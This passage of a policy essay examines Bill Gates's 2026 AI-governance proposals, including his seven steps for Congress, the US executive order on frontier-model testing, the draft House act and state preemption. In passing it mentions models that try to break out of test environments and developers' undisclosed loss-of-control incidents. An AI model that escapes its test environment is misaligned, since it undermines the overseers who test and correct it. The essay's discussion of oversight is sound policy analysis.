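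In aviation, a United Nations agency sets standards that governments write into their own laws. Governments comply largely because their airlines want to fly abroad and other countries can turn away aircraft they consider unsafe. A government could similarly bar foreign companies from selling AI services unless they met a shared standard, though this wouldn't work for models that people had already downloaded.

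The ozone treaties phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They restricted trade with countries that had not joined and helped poorer countries pay for the change. But chemical companies had substitutes to sell, so they could drop the old products and stay in business. Nobody has a harmless substitute for advanced AI, so the ozone treaties are the weakest of the three models for restricting it.

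Gates's goal of a single global body may also be the wrong one. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the search for one institution had already faded because the problems were too varied and international politics too complicated. Many people instead expected several overlapping institutions. These could still do the things Gates admires. For example, one could inspect data centres and another could set standards.

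Gates also proposes a more modest first step. He wants the countries that host leading AI developers, or control critical parts of the supply chain, to begin meeting now to agree on shared norms. The group would be small, mainly the United States and China, along with the places that make advanced chips and the machines for producing them. Taiwan is the most important of those places, but China does not recognise it as a country, so deciding whom to invite would itself be difficult.

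### Seven steps for Congress

The December letter is mostly about American law and is much more specific. Stan lists the seven steps in Gates's order, and The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026) adds details:

1. Lawmakers and their staff use AI in their own work, for instance to summarise bills and analyse budgets.
2. Congress funds pilots of AI in public services that could start within 6 to 12 months, and keeps human help for people who need it.
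3. A central body in the executive branch directs AI policy across federal agencies.
4. The government tracks the job market better, starts retraining workers and changes tax law to favour employment.
5. Developers share safety evaluations before releasing their most advanced models, regulators get the power to enforce restrictions, and companies report serious incidents.
6. Federal standards protect children who use AI companions.
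7. The government strengthens cyber and biological defences, partly by encouraging organisations to replace vulnerable code with secure code that AI has written.

The first two steps promote AI rather than restrain it, although lawmakers who use it every day would also learn about the technology they regulate.

The central body would develop independent safety benchmarks and recruit skilled people into government. In August, the White House had still not put one department or official in charge of AI regulation. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the national cyber director, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary were leading the work together. When GeekWire asked Gates whether he had taken his ideas to the Trump administration, he said the reporter could tell him whom to talk to.

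The White House now also has a Task Force for Super Intelligence, which the director of national intelligence chairs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* describes a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator urged the director and the president's science office to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety. A task force can coordinate agencies, but a later president can abolish it more easily than an office created by Congress.

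A body inside the executive branch answers to the president, so its benchmarks are hard to keep independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. A president could press testers to pass an American model to speed its release, or to fail a model out of anger at the company that made it. Congress could reduce this danger by letting the central body coordinate policy while separate testers, whom the president cannot easily dismiss, publish their own results.

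The safety evaluations in step five would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. In Fried's account, Gates asks companies to share evaluations with the government, which could mean that each company chooses and runs its own tests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and other groups asked the Senate to go further and require audits by independent experts, both before a company starts using a model internally and before it releases one. METR's doubts about Anthropic's risk report support their case for outside auditors.

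Gates also wants federal regulators to be able to enforce restrictions, because sharing test results achieves little if nobody can act on them. Regulators might fine a company, delay a release until the company fixed a fault, or order it to withdraw a model. Neither Fried nor The News International reports what test result would trigger these measures.

Standardised incident reports would let a regulator notice that several companies had the same problem. American pilots have long reported near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, and those who report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty. Near misses are useful because they are far more common than crashes. Lawmakers writing an AI law would have to decide whether a model that tries to break out of its test environment and fails counts as an incident. Companies have reasons to prefer a narrow definition, and the groups that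 wrote to the Senate complained that developers had not been fully open about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models.

### The executive order on testing

The main federal policy on testing advanced models is *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order says its section on AI models does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval.

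An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press. Some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. Trump called off a signing ceremony in May because he disliked the text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China, PBS News reported.

The framework that puts the order into practice is secret. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the framework in September. 高 reports that the framework covers only closed models, which leaves out the open-weight models that Gates fears most.

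Gates told GeekWire that he could not see what threshold the government was examining or "what is the action taken when you cross that threshold". He added, "The whole thing seems so empty to me."

Gates is only partly right about the threshold. The order does require one, but the public can't see it. It also covers only hacking, so a model could be excellent at designing pathogens and never reach it. He is right about the consequence as far as the order's text goes, since it imposes no penalty and lets companies decline to take part.

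In practice, the government has acted much more forcefully than the order suggests. In mid-June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline, according to 高. Later that month, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and officials approved users one by one. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that the programme is voluntary in name, but a company cannot really refuse once the White House considers its model a security risk. Five Democratic senators complained that companies needed clear rules instead of changing instructions.

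These cases strengthen Gates's criticism in one respect, because a developer can face serious consequences without knowing in advance what would trigger them, and the public cannot tell whether officials treat every company alike.

### The draft federal law and the states

Members of both parties in the House of Representatives released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act two days after Trump signed the order. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reports that the draft would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a permanent legal basis and $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Large developers would have to write and follow plans for managing risks before releasing new models, and report critical safety incidents to the centre. The draft would also protect whistleblowers.

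This would provide the incident reports Gates wants and part of what he wants on evaluations. But each developer would write its own plan, and the centre's standards would be voluntary.

| | Who decides | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Director of the National Security Agency | Secret level of hacking ability | Developer may give the government early access |
| Draft House act | Developer, in its own risk plan | New models from "large frontier developers" | Developer must follow its plan and report critical incidents |
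| Gates's letter to Congress | Federal regulators and a central body | "Most advanced" models, with no figure | Developer must share evaluations, and regulators can enforce restrictions |

The draft would also stop states for three years from applying their own laws on AI model development. That would affect laws like California's, which shows that a legislature can answer all three questions. California's law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish safety plans and report critical incidents, and the state can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer that honestly reports a dangerous model can still release it.

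The Trump administration has been trying to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. It issued an order against burdensome ones in December 2025. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

AI companies also disagree about whether federal law should replace state AI laws. OpenAI wants a single national standard to replace them, while Anthropic opposes this unless the federal law is at least as strong. The groups that wrote to the Senate want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Gates's seven steps, as Stan lists them, don't address the question. It matters to Gates's plan because if Congress adopted weak federal rules and overrode state laws, developers could have fewer obligations than they do now.

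### Objections to Gates's plans

Oren Etzioni, the critic of the token tax, told ABC News that the United States does not need new agencies. He wants existing ones to adopt the right policies. Hutchinson reports that Etzioni also saw a contradiction between waiting for new global agencies and Gates's warning that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly".

Etzioni is right that existing agencies could act sooner, and Gates admits that his framework would take years to build. Health and banking regulators also know their fields better than a new AI office would. But no existing agency is the obvious one to regulate a general model that can write contracts, advise patients and find security flaws. Gates's December proposal is closer to Etzioni's view than Gates's August proposal was, because the central body would direct existing agencies. Gates and Etzioni may still disagree about whether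 anyone should be able to overrule those agencies.

Competition with China is a harder problem. Etzioni asked whether the United States would be overtaken if it slowed down, and Trump cited that risk as his reason for rejecting the draft order in May. How much a review reduces a company's lead depends on when it happens. Suppose a company releases a model every three months, has a six-month lead over its Chinese rivals, and faces a one-month government review of each model. If it can train the next model during the review, every release comes a month later, and the lead shrinks to five months and stays there. If it has to wait for approval before it starts the next model, it releases one every four months, and its rivals gain on it every year. A short review before release is therefore much easier to defend against this objection than a rule that stops training.

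The White House also objects to strict requirements in principle. It said in June that overseeing AI models would be government overreach with "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to the law firm King & Spalding. That worry is reasonable when a regulator decides what a chatbot may say about politics, but it applies much less to a test of whether a model can hack into a bank. The administration's own treatment of Anthropic and OpenAI was more intrusive than a published rule with a right of appeal would be.

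Gates's proposal for global agreement is the least convincing. He wants countries to agree on norms before competitive pressure makes it harder to cooperate, but he also says that pressure is already pushing everyone to move at full speed. His request for talks with China is more realistic because it covers only biological and cyber risks. Biology is probably the easier subject, since the US and Chinese governments spy on each other's computers.

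### From rejecting a pause to wanting a slowdown

In 2023 Gates seemed to reject a pause in AI development. He told ABC News that "if you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else", you probably hurt yourself. In August 2026 he wrote that if someone had a credible plan to slow AI down globally, "I would likely support it". He did not expect such a plan, because the geopolitical and economic incentives were too strong.

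The two statements are compatible, since the first was about stopping some developers and the second is about slowing all of them. But Gates's view of speed has changed. In 2023 he wanted the "good guys" to have strong AI, and now he would like everyone to have more time to prepare.

Gates told GeekWire that most people in the industry say they might slow down if everybody else did. Each company may prefer a slower race but keep going for fear of being the only one to slow down. A plan to slow down would be credible if each company could check that its rivals had done so too, and if cheaters stood to lose more than they gained. A government could create these conditions by law within its own country. An agreement between countries would need something like the inspections Gates admires, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could reliably tell what a data centre is being used to train.

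Others want stricter limits on AI than Gates does. In the week of his letter to Congress, Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, demanded an immediate pause on advanced AI systems that pose catastrophic risks, according to Fried. Gates predicted in the August essay that some groups would push to stop AI altogether if governments offered no solutions.

### Agreeing with Amodei, Altman and Brockman

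In the letter to Congress, Gates endorses recent essays by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Fried reports that both essays propose safety standards and restrictions on AI. Amodei told ABC News in June that he wanted the government to have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe AI.

Gates had rejected self-regulation in August, so his support for AI companies' proposals is consistent only if regulators enforce the resulting rules, as step five would allow. Otherwise a company could abandon its own standards as soon as a competitor got ahead. The endorsement also gives lawmakers a reason to believe strict rules are workable, since the people who would have to follow them are asking for some. But lawmakers also have reason to be cautious, because leading developers can afford compliance costs that smaller rivals can't.

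### Prospects in the new Congress

Early coverage of the letter mostly summarised its steps. Fried called it a rare request for specific domestic laws from Gates, whose political work has mostly concerned his foundation's causes, such as global health. AI was already prominent in Washington when the letter appeared. Senator Bernie Sanders had urged the country that week to treat AI as a national emergency, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, had counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September.

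Any of those bills that have not passed will expire when the new Congress meets in January, and their sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will then hold the majority. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, hopes this will bring more attention to consumer protection (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). The coalition is also asking for safety standards, so the argument has partly moved from whether to have rules to how strict they should be.

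Gates calls his plan "a bipartisan AI agenda", and it will need Republican votes. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to get past a filibuster, and overriding a Trump veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Congress could adopt the first step, using AI in its own offices, without Trump's approval. Pilot projects in public services and better cyber defences fit his existing policies. He is least likely to sign mandatory evaluations with enforcement powers, because his own order already ruled out mandatory approval.

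The central body has an encouraging precedent in the office of the national cyber director, which now helps lead the work on AI testing. Congress created that office in a defence bill that became law over Trump's veto in January 2021. Trump had vetoed the bill for other reasons, and the office's supporters were helped by the fact that Congress passes a defence bill every year. Lawmakers could add an AI office to the next one, though they could not make the president listen to it, and the process would probably take longer than Gates's 100 days, which end in mid-April.
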